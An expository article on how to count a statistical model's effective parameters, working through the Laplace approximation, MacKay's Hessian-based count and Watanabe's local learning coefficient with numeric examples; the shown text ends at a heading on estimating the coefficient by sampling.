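# Hessian-based effective parameter counts and the local learning coefficient

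## What it means to count a model's parameters

The effective number of parameters of a statistical model is the number of its adjustable quantities that the data determine, which may be far smaller than the number it contains. Statisticians need this number to compare models fairly, because a model with more freedom fits any data set better, including its noise, and the comparison has to correct for that. Counting the coefficients is enough for a straight line or a small polynomial, but not for neural networks, whose parameters (the weights) number in the millions or billions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, cites a result of Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with only 2n + k weights can fit any labels on n points in k dimensions. Error bounds based on the number of weights therefore cannot explain why large networks predict well on new data. Counting parameters can also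 mislead for simpler models. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, mention a model that predicts with the sum of its parameters. Even if it has a thousand parameters, the data determine only their sum.

Two replacements for the raw count have grown up in Bayesian statistics. Both start from the shape of the loss near its minimum.

### The loss and its curvature

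Given an input x and parameters w, a model assigns a probability p(y | x, w) to each possible output y. Training on n examples means looking for the w that makes the observed outputs most probable or, what comes to the same thing, minimizes the average negative log-likelihood:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w)

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that this definition of the loss, L_n, covers the usual losses of machine learning. L_n is the squared error, up to constants, if the model is a prediction plus Gaussian noise of fixed size, and the cross-entropy if the model gives a probability to each class. As the amount of data grows without limit, the average L_n converges to a fixed function L(w), the population loss.

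A simple example is a line through the origin, y = wx plus noise of variance 1, with inputs scaled so that x² averages 1. If the true slope is c, the loss L(w) exceeds its minimum by ½(w − c)². This is a parabola with its bottom at w = c, and its second derivative, which is 1 here, measures how sharply the loss rises on either side.

With d parameters, the second derivatives of the loss form a d-by-d matrix, the Hessian H, whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative with respect to w_i and w_j. H has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and each one's eigenvalue h_i is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A step of small length t away from a minimum in that direction raises the loss by about ½h_i t². The data constrain the parameters tightly in directions where h_i is large. Where h_i is zero, the loss does not change to second order, and the data constrain the parameters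 weakly or not at all.

The Fisher information matrix measures how much a small step in each parameter direction changes the model's predicted distribution. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of log p with respect to w_i times the derivative with respect to w_j, averaged over outputs drawn from the model itself. Watanabe (2012) notes in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* that this matrix equals the Hessian at any parameter that reproduces the true distribution exactly. Elsewhere the two can differ. For example, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues at a saddle, while the Fisher information matrix never has them.

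### From the posterior to a price per parameter

A Bayesian treats the parameters as uncertain. The prior φ(w) is a probability distribution that states which values are plausible before any data arrive, and the posterior is the distribution that remains afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them: the posterior equals the likelihood times the prior, divided by a normalizing constant. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, names that constant the evidence. It is the probability of the data averaged over the prior,

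Z = ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

and its negative logarithm, F = −log Z, is the free energy. A model with low free energy is one that, prior included, gave the observed data a high probability in advance. Flexible models start at a disadvantage here. They can accommodate many different data sets, so they cannot have given a high probability to each of them.

MacKay shows the disadvantage by splitting the evidence into the likelihood at the best fit and the Occam factor. The Occam factor is roughly the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior, which is the fraction of the initially plausible range that remains plausible given the data. For the line y = wx with a flat prior over a range of length 10, the posterior after n examples is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n and effective width √(2π/n). At n = 10,000 that width is about 0.025, so the Occam factor is 0.0025 and adds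 6.0 to the free energy. Of this, ½ log n contributes 4.6 and the choice of prior range contributes 1.4. At a million examples the first part is 6.9, while the second is still 1.4.

For d parameters, the same calculation is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian fitted at the minimum w₀.

1. Expand the loss around w₀. The first derivatives vanish there, so the leading change is the quadratic term ½(w − w₀)ᵀH(w − w₀).
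2. Put this into the integral for Z and treat the prior as constant near w₀, since for large n only a small neighbourhood matters.
3. Use the eigenvectors of H as axes. The integral then falls apart into d separate Gaussian integrals, and the one along direction i equals √(2π/(n h_i)).

Multiplying the pieces and taking the negative logarithm gives

F ≈ n L_n(w₀) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H − log φ(w₀) − (d/2) log 2π,

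where det H is the product of the eigenvalues. Only the first two terms grow with n. If we keep those and drop the rest, the result is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz published in 1978; many textbooks print twice this quantity. In a comparison between two models it works as a tariff. At n = 10,000 an additional parameter has to lower the total loss over all the examples by more than 4.6 to be worth having.

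Levine interprets the penalty geometrically. The posterior shrinks to a ball whose radius is of order n^(−1/2). In d dimensions, such a ball has a volume of order n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that volume is (d/2) log n. The penalty therefore measures how small a region of parameter space the posterior concentrates in.

Lau and colleagues, following an older practice, write the free energy for large n as a multiple of n plus a multiple of log n. The coefficient of n is the lowest loss the model can reach, and the coefficient of log n is, by definition, the model's complexity. When the Laplace approximation holds, the complexity is d/2, so doubling it gives an ordinary parameter count. The remaining question is what the complexity is when the approximation fails. This analysis concerns Bayesian averaging over w. Gradient descent instead steps downhill repeatedly and ends at a single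 w, and Levine lists as an open question whether the same geometry governs which w it reaches.

### Two parameters that do the work of one

Replacing the slope w in the line with a product of two parameters gives the model y = abx. This is the smallest case of a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another with no other operations in between. The new model has two parameters instead of one but contains exactly the same lines.

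The excess loss is now ½(ab − c)². If the true slope c is 6, the excess loss is zero at every point on the curve ab = 6, including (2, 3), (1, 6) and (12, ½). At each of these points, the second derivative is b² with respect to a and a² with respect to b, and the mixed derivative is ab. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are therefore a² + b² and 0. At (2, 3) they are 13 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 points along (2, −3), which is tangent to the curve. Moving along the curve in this direction raises a and lowers b while keeping their product at 6.

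In the third step of the Laplace calculation, one of the two integrals is now √(2π/(13n)), which is correct, but the other has a zero in the denominator, so the term ½ log det H goes to minus infinity. This matters in practice because earlier work on neural networks used log det H to measure how flat a minimum is. Lau and colleagues object that for networks the quantity is not even well defined. The failure doesn't show up in BIC because BIC has no determinant. Its penalty, 9.2 at n = 10,000, still counts two parameters when the data have determined only one.

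Here the parameter count is easy to correct by changing coordinates to u = ab and v = a. The excess loss becomes ½(u − 6)², which is quadratic in u and exactly flat in v. Integrating out v leaves ½ as the coefficient of log n, the same as for the line with a single slope. A minimum is called minimally singular if a smooth change of coordinates makes the loss quadratic in some directions and exactly flat in all the others. At such a minimum, the number of non-zero Hessian eigenvalues can replace d.

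If the true slope is 0 instead, the perfect settings are the two axes, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. At (2, 0) the eigenvalues are 4 and 0, and the count of one still makes sense. At the origin every second derivative vanishes and the count is zero, although the model is not constant there. Along the diagonal a = b = t, the excess loss rises as ½t⁴. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, a tutorial on singular learning theory, calls a count of zero at such a point "ridiculous". No smooth change of coordinates turns the loss near the crossing into a bowl with some flat directions added.

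Watanabe calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions (the parameters are then identifiable) and the Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. Any other model is singular. The classical formula is safe for regular models but not for singular ones. The line y = wx meets both conditions. The product model y = abx meets neither. Its Fisher information matrix is not invertible at any point, because the derivatives of abx with respect to a and b are bx and ax, one of which is always a multiple of the other.

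Losing identifiability matters less than having degenerate Fisher information. In a network with ten hidden units, permuting the units leaves the function unchanged, so each good setting of the weights has 10! copies, about 3.6 million. If each copy is a separate minimum with positive curvature in every direction, MacKay's remedy is to multiply the evidence by the number of copies. This lowers the free energy by about 15 for any n and leaves the coefficient of log n unchanged. Degenerate Fisher information can change that coefficient, and it can occur even in an identifiable model. In y = w³x, each w gives a different line, but the Fisher information is 9w⁴, which vanishes at w = 0.

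Singular models are common. Watanabe lists neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions, Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models, and explains that they are singular because of the layers and hidden variables they use to extract structure from data. The degeneracy is easy to find in a neural network. Levine observes that if one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding row of the preceding matrix can change freely without affecting the output.

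### Two answers and one notation

The first answer still uses the Hessian but lets each direction count as a fraction. MacKay's effective number of parameters is the sum of h_i/(h_i + z) over all directions, so a direction whose curvature h_i is much larger than the cut-off z counts as nearly one, and a direction whose curvature is much smaller counts as nearly zero. The second answer does not assume that the loss is quadratic. It uses the volume of the region near a minimum where the loss is within ε of its lowest value. As ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks as ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss has positive curvature in all d directions at the minimum, λ is d/2. Watanabe proved that λ replaces d/2 in the free energy under conditions that allow singular models.

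The papers use the same Greek letters for different quantities, so the table fixes one usage. MacKay writes λ for eigenvalues and γ for his effective number of parameters. Lau and colleagues write λ for the learning coefficient, as Watanabe does, and γ for the strength of the pull that keeps a sampling procedure near a trained solution. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) uses λ in both senses, with a subscript for the eigenvalues and an argument for the coefficient. MacKay computes his eigenvalues from the loss summed over the examples, so they are n times the h_i defined above. His α is the inverse of a variance, whereas Maddox and colleagues write α² for the variance.

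| Symbol or term | Meaning | Also written |
|---|---|---|
| h_i | Eigenvalue of the Hessian of the average loss per example | λ_i, λ_a |
| α | Prior precision: inverse variance of the Gaussian prior on the weights, equivalent to the strength of weight decay (a penalty on squared weights in training) | α⁻², where α² is the variance |
| N_eff(z) | MacKay's effective number of parameters, the sum of h_i/(h_i + z), with cut-off z = α/n | γ |
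| r | Hessian rank: number of non-zero h_i at a minimum | |
| λ | Local learning coefficient (LLC), the exact volume exponent; 2λ is the figure to compare with a parameter count | local RLCT (real log canonical threshold) |
| Estimated LLC | Number obtained by sampling weights near a trained solution | λ with a hat |
| g | Localization strength: how firmly a Gaussian pull keeps the sampler near that solution | γ |
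| ν | Singular fluctuation: a second constant of singular learning theory, which governs the gap between Bayesian training and test loss | |

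## MacKay's effective number of parameters

Regularization penalizes large weights so that a model does not fit noise, and MacKay's count came out of the practical question of how strong the penalty should be. Suppose the penalty is (α/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A very large α makes the fitted curve nearly flat, so it misses the data, while a very small α lets the curve oscillate to pass close to every noisy point. The penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior of precision α, so each α gives a different model with its own evidence. The α with the highest evidence satisfies an equation in which one side is the effective number of parameters.

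### Gull's image problem

Gull (1989), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Methods*, reached a version of this equation while reconstructing images from blurred and noisy data. Statisticians already knew a similar quantity. Maddox and colleagues trace it to Cleveland's 1979 work on splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces) and credit Gull with its first Bayesian use.

Gull's prior favours images close to a default image, and it measures closeness by entropy instead of squared distance. To choose its strength α, the usual practice was to adjust α until the misfit χ² (the sum of the squared residuals divided by the noise variance) equalled the number of data points. Gull objected that χ² has this average value only for the true image. A reconstruction fitted to the data also fits part of the noise, so its residuals should be smaller. The rule ignores this and therefore underfits. On data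 with little or no blur, it shifts the whole reconstruction one standard deviation towards the default. In radio astronomy, where nearly all of the data can be noise, χ² is close to the number of data points for any reasonable α, so the rule does not help to choose α.

Gull maximized the evidence and got a different condition, in which 2α times the distance between the reconstruction and the default image equals the number of "good" measurements. This number is a sum with one term between 0 and 1 for each direction in the space of images.

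Gull tried this on a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels, after blurring it and adding noise. The result disappointed him because ripples ran through the picture. He blamed the prior. The flat default image was so far from the photograph that the well-measured directions could fit only with a small α, which left the poorly measured directions almost unsmoothed. He then used a prior that favours similar values in neighbouring pixels, and called the new results excellent.

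### Deriving the count

MacKay credits the framework to Gull and John Skilling, and works it out for a Gaussian prior on the weights and a quadratic loss, where every integral is exact. Take the eigenvectors of the Hessian as axes, and let m_i be the coordinate along axis i of the weights that fit the data best without any prior. The total loss over n examples then exceeds its minimum by ½ Σ n h_i (w_i − m_i)², and the prior adds ½α Σ w_i². The sum of the two is smallest at the most probable weights w*, whose coordinates are

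w*_i = m_i · n h_i / (n h_i + α) = m_i · h_i / (h_i + z), with z = α/n.

As in the Laplace calculation, the evidence is then a product of one-dimensional Gaussian integrals. Along axis i the prior has standard deviation 1/√α and the posterior has 1/√(n h_i + α). Apart from the height of the peak, each integral contributes the ratio of these two widths. The logarithm of the evidence is therefore

log Z(α) = −n L_n(w*) − (α/2)‖w*‖² − ½ Σ log((n h_i + α)/α).

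The first term measures the fit. The other two make up the logarithm of the Occam factor, now with a Gaussian prior instead of the flat one used for the line y = wx. One penalizes the weights' distance from zero, and the other penalizes how much the posterior has contracted. Lowering α widens the prior, which reduces the distance penalty and increases the contraction penalty.

To find the best α, differentiate. The weights w* change with α too, but they minimize the loss plus the penalty, so to first order their movement has no effect on the first two terms. Those terms contribute −½‖w*‖² to the derivative. The third contributes ½ Σ [1/α − 1/(n h_i + α)], which equals (1/2α) Σ n h_i/(n h_i + α). Setting the total to zero and multiplying by 2α gives

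α‖w*‖² = Σ h_i/(h_i + z) = N_eff(z).

MacKay interprets this equation as an estimate of the prior's variance. Rearranged, it is 1/α = ‖w*‖²/N_eff, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of weights that the data determine. Dividing by all d weights would underestimate the variance. The weights that the data don't determine are near zero only because of the prior, so they provide no information about how widely weights spread.

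The calculation must integrate over the weights before it maximizes over α. The prior density at w = 0 grows as α^(d/2), so maximizing over w and α together can raise the result without limit by setting every weight to zero and letting α go to infinity. Gull warns of the same problem in image reconstruction, where the joint maximum usually lies at a large α and returns the default image.

### What a fraction of a parameter means

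Each term of N_eff is the fraction by which the data reduce the variance of a weight along one axis. Along axis i, the prior variance is 1/α and the posterior variance is 1/(n h_i + α). The ratio of posterior to prior variance is α/(n h_i + α), and one minus this ratio is h_i/(h_i + z). This term is close to 1 when the data determine the weight almost completely, and 0 when they don't constrain it at all.

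Maddox and colleagues use this to relate the count to posterior contraction, which they define as the total variance of the prior minus the total variance of the posterior. For linear regression, the contraction equals the prior variance 1/α times N_eff. They also prove that when a linear model has more parameters (d) than data points (n), the posterior variance equals the prior variance in d − n directions. These directions add nothing to N_eff, so N_eff cannot exceed n however many parameters the model has.

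The same fraction multiplies the best-fit coordinate m_i in the formula for w*, so the prior leaves a well-measured coordinate almost at its best-fit value and moves an unmeasured one to zero. The 2024 thesis *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* follows MacKay in using this relationship to define the count more generally, as the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix that turns the best-fit weights into the most probable ones. This definition still works if the prior has different widths in different directions.

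Early stopping has a similar effect on networks trained without a penalty. Gradient descent that starts at zero and takes very small steps reaches m_i(1 − exp(−h_i t)) along axis i after time t, so it also fits the steep directions first and hardly moves in the flat ones. At t = 1/z, it has covered 63 percent of the distance to m_i in a direction with h_i = z, compared with 50 percent under the prior. MacKay noted the similarity but preferred the explicit prior, which he considered more robust and easier to repeat.

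The count also measures how much noise the model has fitted. A parameter that the data determine inevitably fits some of the noise. For example, the sample variance has a divisor of n − 1 because the mean is estimated from the same n numbers. According to MacKay, each well-determined parameter typically reduces χ² by one unit, while a parameter determined by the prior does not reduce it. Moody (1992) used this property to estimate test error from training error.

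### Five directions, 3.4 parameters

Consider a model with five parameters whose Hessian has eigenvalues 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0. With n = 10,000 examples and a prior precision of α = 100, the cut-off is z = 0.01 and the prior standard deviation is 0.1 in every direction.

| h_i | Posterior standard deviation | h_i/(h_i + z) | ½ log((n h_i + α)/α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.999 | 3.45 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 2.31 |
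| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.909 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.500 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 3.40 | 7.31 |

The model has about 3.40 effective parameters out of 5. The Hessian rank is 4, and the difference comes almost entirely from the fourth direction, where the data and the prior constrain the weight equally.

The last column gives the amount that contraction in each direction subtracts from the log evidence. This amount keeps growing after the count has levelled off. The first two directions both count as nearly 1, but the first subtracts 3.45 and the second 2.31, because the data determine the first weight about three times as precisely. The total of 7.31 means that the volume of plausible weights has shrunk by a factor of about 1,500. MacKay interprets this by treating the model as a collection of about 1,500 equivalent submodels, only one of which remains after the data arrive.

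N_eff therefore measures how fast the contraction penalty changes with log α, not the Bayesian penalty for complexity itself. If log α falls by a small amount, the contraction penalty rises by about ½N_eff times that amount. Both quantities depend on the same eigenvalues, but two models with the same N_eff can have different Occam factors.

### Re-estimating the prior and the noise

The equation for the best α has α on both sides, since N_eff and w* depend on it. MacKay solves it by repetition, and treats the noise level in the same way. Write σ² for the variance of the noise. Differentiating the log evidence with respect to the noise level gives

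σ² = (sum of squared residuals) / (n − N_eff).

The procedure alternates between fitting and updating.

1. Find w* by minimizing the loss plus the penalty at the current α and σ².
2. Compute the eigenvalues of the Hessian at w* and, from them, N_eff(α/n).
3. Replace α with N_eff/‖w*‖², and σ² with the value from the formula above.
4. Repeat until the values settle. Each new σ² rescales all the eigenvalues, because the loss contains the squared residuals divided by 2σ².

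The updates to α can converge quickly. Suppose the noise level is fixed and the best-fit coordinates in the four curved directions of the five-direction model are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. At α = 100 the prior shrinks them to 0.200, 0.198, 0.091 and 0.050, and the flat direction stays at zero. The sum of their squares is 0.0899, so the new α is 3.40/0.0899 = 37.8. The next round gives 39.1, and later rounds don't change it. The weaker prior raises the count from 3.40 to 3.68, mostly because the fourth direction now counts as 0.72.

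The Bayesian noise estimate differs from older estimates when a model has many parameters. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by n ignores the noise that the model has fitted. Dividing by n − d, as in ordinary least squares, assumes that every parameter has fitted some noise, and gives a negative variance estimate if d is larger than n. The Bayesian divisor, n − N_eff, is positive even then because N_eff is less than n.

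Computing all the eigenvalues takes the most computation. MacKay avoids it by writing the count as d − α times the trace of the posterior covariance matrix, and cites a method by Skilling that estimates this trace with random vectors in time proportional to d². Gull needed this method for his photograph, whose 16,384 pixels give a Hessian with 16,384 rows.

MacKay tested the choice of α on 37 noisy points along a curve. His model was a sum of 60 bell-shaped functions with adjustable heights, so it had more parameters than data points. The evidence was highest at α = 2.5, with a one-standard-deviation interval from 1.3 to 5.0. He also measured the prediction error on two test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set. The α with the lowest error was below 2.5 for one test set and above it for the other, and these two values were further apart than the ends of the interval. On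 this problem, α could be estimated more precisely from the 37 training points than from either test set. He fixed the noise at its true value throughout, so these trials do not test the formula for σ².

MacKay fitted polynomials of increasing degree to the same data, and the evidence rose to a maximum at 38 coefficients and then declined. With the bell-shaped functions it did not decline, even when he used far more of them than there were data points. Raising the degree lets a polynomial make new predictions, but adding bell-shaped functions of the same width does not, because the width already limits how sharply the curve can bend. In terms of the Hessian, the directions these functions add are almost flat, so they contribute almost nothing to the effective parameter count or the contraction penalty.

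### The robot arm

MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, applied the method to neural networks, where the loss is no longer quadratic. He trained networks of different sizes on noisy examples to predict the two coordinates of a robot arm's hand from the arm's two joint angles. He then compared the evidence for each network with its error on new data.

MacKay first used one α for all the weights, and the evidence did not reliably predict test error. He attributed this to the prior. With a single α, every weight is modeled as a draw from the same distribution, although weights in different layers have different roles and natural sizes. For example, if the input angles are in degrees instead of radians, the weights on the inputs have to be about 57 times smaller to compute the same function, while all the other weights stay the same.

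He then divided the weights into three classes, each with its own α: the weights from the inputs to the hidden units, the biases of the hidden units (constants added to their inputs), and the weights and biases of the output units. The count for a class is the sum over its weights of one minus the ratio of posterior to prior variance. Each update sets the class's α to this count divided by the sum of the class's squared weights. The three counts add up to the count for the network. With the separate priors, networks with higher evidence also tended to have lower test error.

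This is encouraging but limited support for the method. The problem was small and artificial, and MacKay looked for a better prior because the test error had shown that the first one was poor, so the final agreement is not a prediction made in advance. He defended this approach, arguing that a mismatch between evidence and test error indicates a wrong assumption in the model, which someone who simply picks the α with the lowest test error never discovers. His example was image reconstruction, Gull's field. He argued that it had made no progress for years because nobody had used the Bayesian α, and that the poor images this α produced prompted the search for better priors.

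Thodberg obtained similar results on real measurements in *Bayesian Backprop in Action*. He applied the framework to spectroscopy at the Danish Meat Research Institute and extended it to networks with pruned connections. The networks with the highest evidence generalized well, and he combined several of them into a committee.

MacKay did not expect evidence and test error to agree perfectly, even for a good model. Test error is noisy unless the test set is large, and the model with the highest evidence is only the most plausible one, so another model will sometimes have lower test error. Test error is also usually measured at the single setting w*, while the evidence depends on the whole posterior around it. Two models can therefore have the same best fit, and so the same test error, while the one whose prior allowed more possibilities has lower evidence.

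MacKay does prove one general result in favour of comparing models by their evidence. If one of the candidate models generated the data, its log evidence, averaged over possible data sets, is higher than that of any other fixed model. A false model can still have higher evidence on a particular data set, and the result does not apply when all the candidates are wrong.

### Conditions on the derivation

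The derivation requires the loss to be quadratic wherever the posterior has appreciable mass. Linear models with Gaussian noise meet this condition exactly. For other models, MacKay expected from the central limit theorem that, with enough data, the posterior would consist of nearly Gaussian peaks. This holds for regular models but not for the product model y = abx with a true slope of zero, whose N_eff at the origin is 0 for any α. If the posterior has several separate peaks, N_eff describes only the one around w*.

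Networks have a further problem even at an ordinary solution. Training with a penalty ends where the slope of the loss balances the slope of the penalty. This point is not a minimum of the loss, so the Hessian there can have slightly negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of −0.9z contributes −9 to the sum, which cannot be interpreted as a share of a parameter. This problem cannot arise with a quadratic loss, because its Hessian is the same everywhere.

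The derivative in α also relies on that constancy. In a network, changing α moves w*, which changes the eigenvalues, and the derivation ignores this effect. MacKay acknowledges the omission, which is still common. For example, *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) sets its prior with MacKay's update for the last layer of a network, holding the fitted weights and their curvature fixed. It describes this as an approximation to maximizing the evidence, since a full maximization would refit the model at every value of the prior strength.

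The prior also sets the scale for measuring curvature. MacKay rotates and stretches the axes until the prior is equally wide in every direction, then computes the eigenvalues. A prior with different relative widths would give different eigenvalues and a different count, which is why Maddox and colleagues compare only models with the same parameterization.

The method uses a single value of α chosen after seeing the data. MacKay admits that this bothered him at first, because a prior is supposed to come before the data. Strictly, one should average the predictions over all values of α, weighted by their posterior probability. He considers the shortcut justified when that probability has one strong peak and the posterior for the weights changes little across it. In a later paper comparing the two approaches, MacKay argues that the resulting prediction error is negligible under straightforward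 conditions.

The width of the peak also depends on the count. The standard deviation of log α is about √(2/N_eff), an approximation that MacKay considers valid if only a few eigenvalues lie within a factor of e of the cut-off z. The five-direction model has 3.68 effective parameters, which gives a standard deviation of 0.74, so α is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. With 200 effective parameters, the uncertainty would be about 10 percent.

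## The local learning coefficient

MacKay's count assumes that the loss is quadratic wherever the posterior has appreciable mass. The local learning coefficient doesn't need this assumption, because it is defined using volume instead of curvature.

Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss L, and take a ball around it small enough that no point inside has a lower loss. Write V(ε) for the volume of the parameters in the ball whose excess loss, L(w) − L(w*), is below ε. Lau and colleagues, adapting a theorem from Watanabe's 2009 book to a single minimum, give its behaviour as ε goes to zero:

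V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a positive constant and the multiplicity m is a positive integer. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient at w*, and it is always rational. If m is 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume is a power of ε. If m is 2 or more, the volume exceeds that power by a factor that grows very slowly as ε shrinks.

Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as a number of bits. Specifying a region that fills a fraction p of the ball takes −log₂ p bits, so halving an already small tolerance takes about λ more bits. In a quadratic bowl, halving the tolerance narrows the region by a factor of √2 in each of the d directions, which takes half a bit per direction, or d/2 bits in total.

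### Five cases by hand

With one parameter, the excess loss w² is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For w⁴ the interval is |w| < ε^(1/4), with length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For w₁² + w₂² the region is a disc with radius ε^(1/2) and area πε, so λ = 1.

The excess loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero on both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross along them. Its area is easier to measure inside the square from −1 to 1 than inside a ball, and the exponent is the same. For a given w₂, the condition is |w₁| < ε^(1/2)/w₂². Every w₁ in the square meets it when |w₂| < ε^(1/4), which gives a strip of area 4ε^(1/4). Integrating over the remaining values of w₂ adds 4ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The total is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4.

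For w₁²w₂² the condition is |w₁| < ε^(1/2)/|w₂|. The strip |w₂| < ε^(1/2) has area 4ε^(1/2). The area outside the strip is the integral of 2ε^(1/2)/|w₂|, which equals 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm appears because the two arms of the cross are equally wide. For w₁²w₂⁴ the arm along w₂ = 0 is much wider than the other and alone determines the exponent, so m = 1.

| Excess loss | Volume below ε | λ | m | Share of the interval or square at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Share at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
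|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | 1/4 | 1 | 19% | 2% |
| w₁²w₂² | 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) + 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.10% |

A logarithmic factor can distort the fitted exponent even at very small tolerances. Fitting a plain power of ε to the two shares in the last row gives an exponent of 0.43 instead of 0.5.

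Multiplying the loss by a constant rescales ε, which changes c but not λ or m. The last row therefore also applies to the product model y = abx with a true slope of zero, whose excess loss is ½a²b². At the origin, where the two axes cross and every second derivative is zero, 2λ is 1.

### Sums and products of separate variables

Suppose the excess loss is f(u) + g(v), where u and v are separate groups of parameters and neither term is negative. If the sum is below ε, both terms are below ε. Conversely, if both terms are below ε/2, the sum is below ε. The volume therefore lies between V_f(ε/2)V_g(ε/2) and V_f(ε)V_g(ε). Both bounds have the exponent λ_f + λ_g, so the coefficients add. The powers of the logarithm also add, so m − 1 = (m_f − 1) + (m_g − 1). *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) states this rule for any number of groups.

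At a regular minimum, every eigenvalue h_i of the Hessian is positive. In coordinates u_i along the eigenvectors, the excess loss is ½h₁u₁² + … + ½h_d u_d² plus higher-order terms, which change this sum by at most a constant factor close to the minimum. By the rule, each direction contributes 1/2, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. The sizes of the eigenvalues affect only c. A direction in which the loss does not change at all contributes nothing to λ.

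The learning coefficient of a product f(u)g(v) is the smaller of the coefficients of f and g, and if the two are equal, their multiplicities add. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives the example of a network that multiplies its input by a, raises the result to the power q and multiplies by b. If the true function is zero, the excess loss is proportional to b²a^(2q). The factor b² has coefficient 1/2 and the factor a^(2q) has 1/(2q), so λ = 1/(2q). For any other true function that the network can represent, λ is 1/2.

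The coefficient therefore depends on the true function as well as on the model, and a low value does not mean that the function is simple in any other sense. Lau and colleagues illustrated this with a one-parameter model in which specifying a random lookup table takes less information than specifying the identity function. The model predicts w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is the random table. If f₁ is true, the solution is w = 1 and the loss rises quadratically, so λ = 1/2. If f₂ is true, the solution is w = 0 and the loss rises as w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16.

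### Resolution of singularities

Most losses are not sums or products of separate variables, but resolution of singularities, a theorem Hironaka proved in 1964, can reduce them to products. The theorem applies to any analytic function, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near each point, and gives a finite set of coordinate changes w = g(u) that together cover the neighbourhood of the minimum. In each one, the excess loss becomes a product u₁^(2k₁)…u_d^(2k_d), and the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches volume becomes |u₁^(h₁)…u_d^(h_d)|, both up to positive factors. The exponents k_j and h_j are whole numbers (these h_j are unrelated to the Hessian eigenvalues). Along coordinate u_j, the volume then shrinks with exponent (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest of these ratios over all coordinates and all the coordinate changes is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates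 that attain it within one coordinate change.

Substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns w₁² + w₂² into u₁²(1 + u₂²), with a stretching factor of |u₁|. The ratio for u₁ is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with the area of the disc. Watanabe works through a neural network with three parameters whose excess loss is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Covering the neighbourhood of the origin takes four coordinate changes. Two give a smallest ratio of 1 and the other two give 3/4, so λ = 3/4 and the three parameters count as 2λ = 1.5.

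Many papers define λ through the function ζ(z) = ∫ (L(w) − L(w*))^z φ(w) dw instead of through volume. This integral converges for positive z, and its extension to negative z first becomes infinite at z = −λ. For L(w) = w² on the interval from 0 to 1 with a flat prior, ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1), which is infinite at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2.

### How λ enters the free energy

The posterior weights each parameter by roughly exp(−n × excess loss). This weight is close to 1 if the excess loss is far below 1/n and close to 0 if it is far above. Apart from the factor for the best fit, the evidence is therefore roughly the prior probability of the region with excess loss below 1/n. That probability is proportional to V(1/n), which is c n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a constant.

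This argument uses the population loss, whereas the evidence contains the training loss L_n. Watanabe's theorem takes account of the random difference between the two:

F = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n.

Here w₀ minimizes the population loss, and R_n is a random remainder whose distribution converges as n grows. If several parameters minimize the loss, the ones with the smallest local coefficient occupy the most volume, so λ in this formula is that coefficient.

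In a singular model, the region the posterior occupies shrinks as n^(−λ) instead of n^(−d/2), so 2λ replaces the parameter count d. For the product model with a true slope of zero, the BIC penalty at n = 10,000 is 9.2. In Watanabe's formula, the λ term adds 4.6 and the multiplicity term subtracts 2.2, giving a penalty of 2.4 before the remainder is included.

Lau and colleagues derive the same expansion for a small ball around a single minimum w*, using the loss and λ of that minimum. This allows comparisons between solutions of one network. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another's but a λ lower by 2. Ignoring the smaller terms, the first solution has the lower free energy while 0.001n is less than 2 log n, which holds up to about 20,000 examples. With more data, the posterior moves to the more complex solution with the lower loss.

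### Estimating λ by sampling

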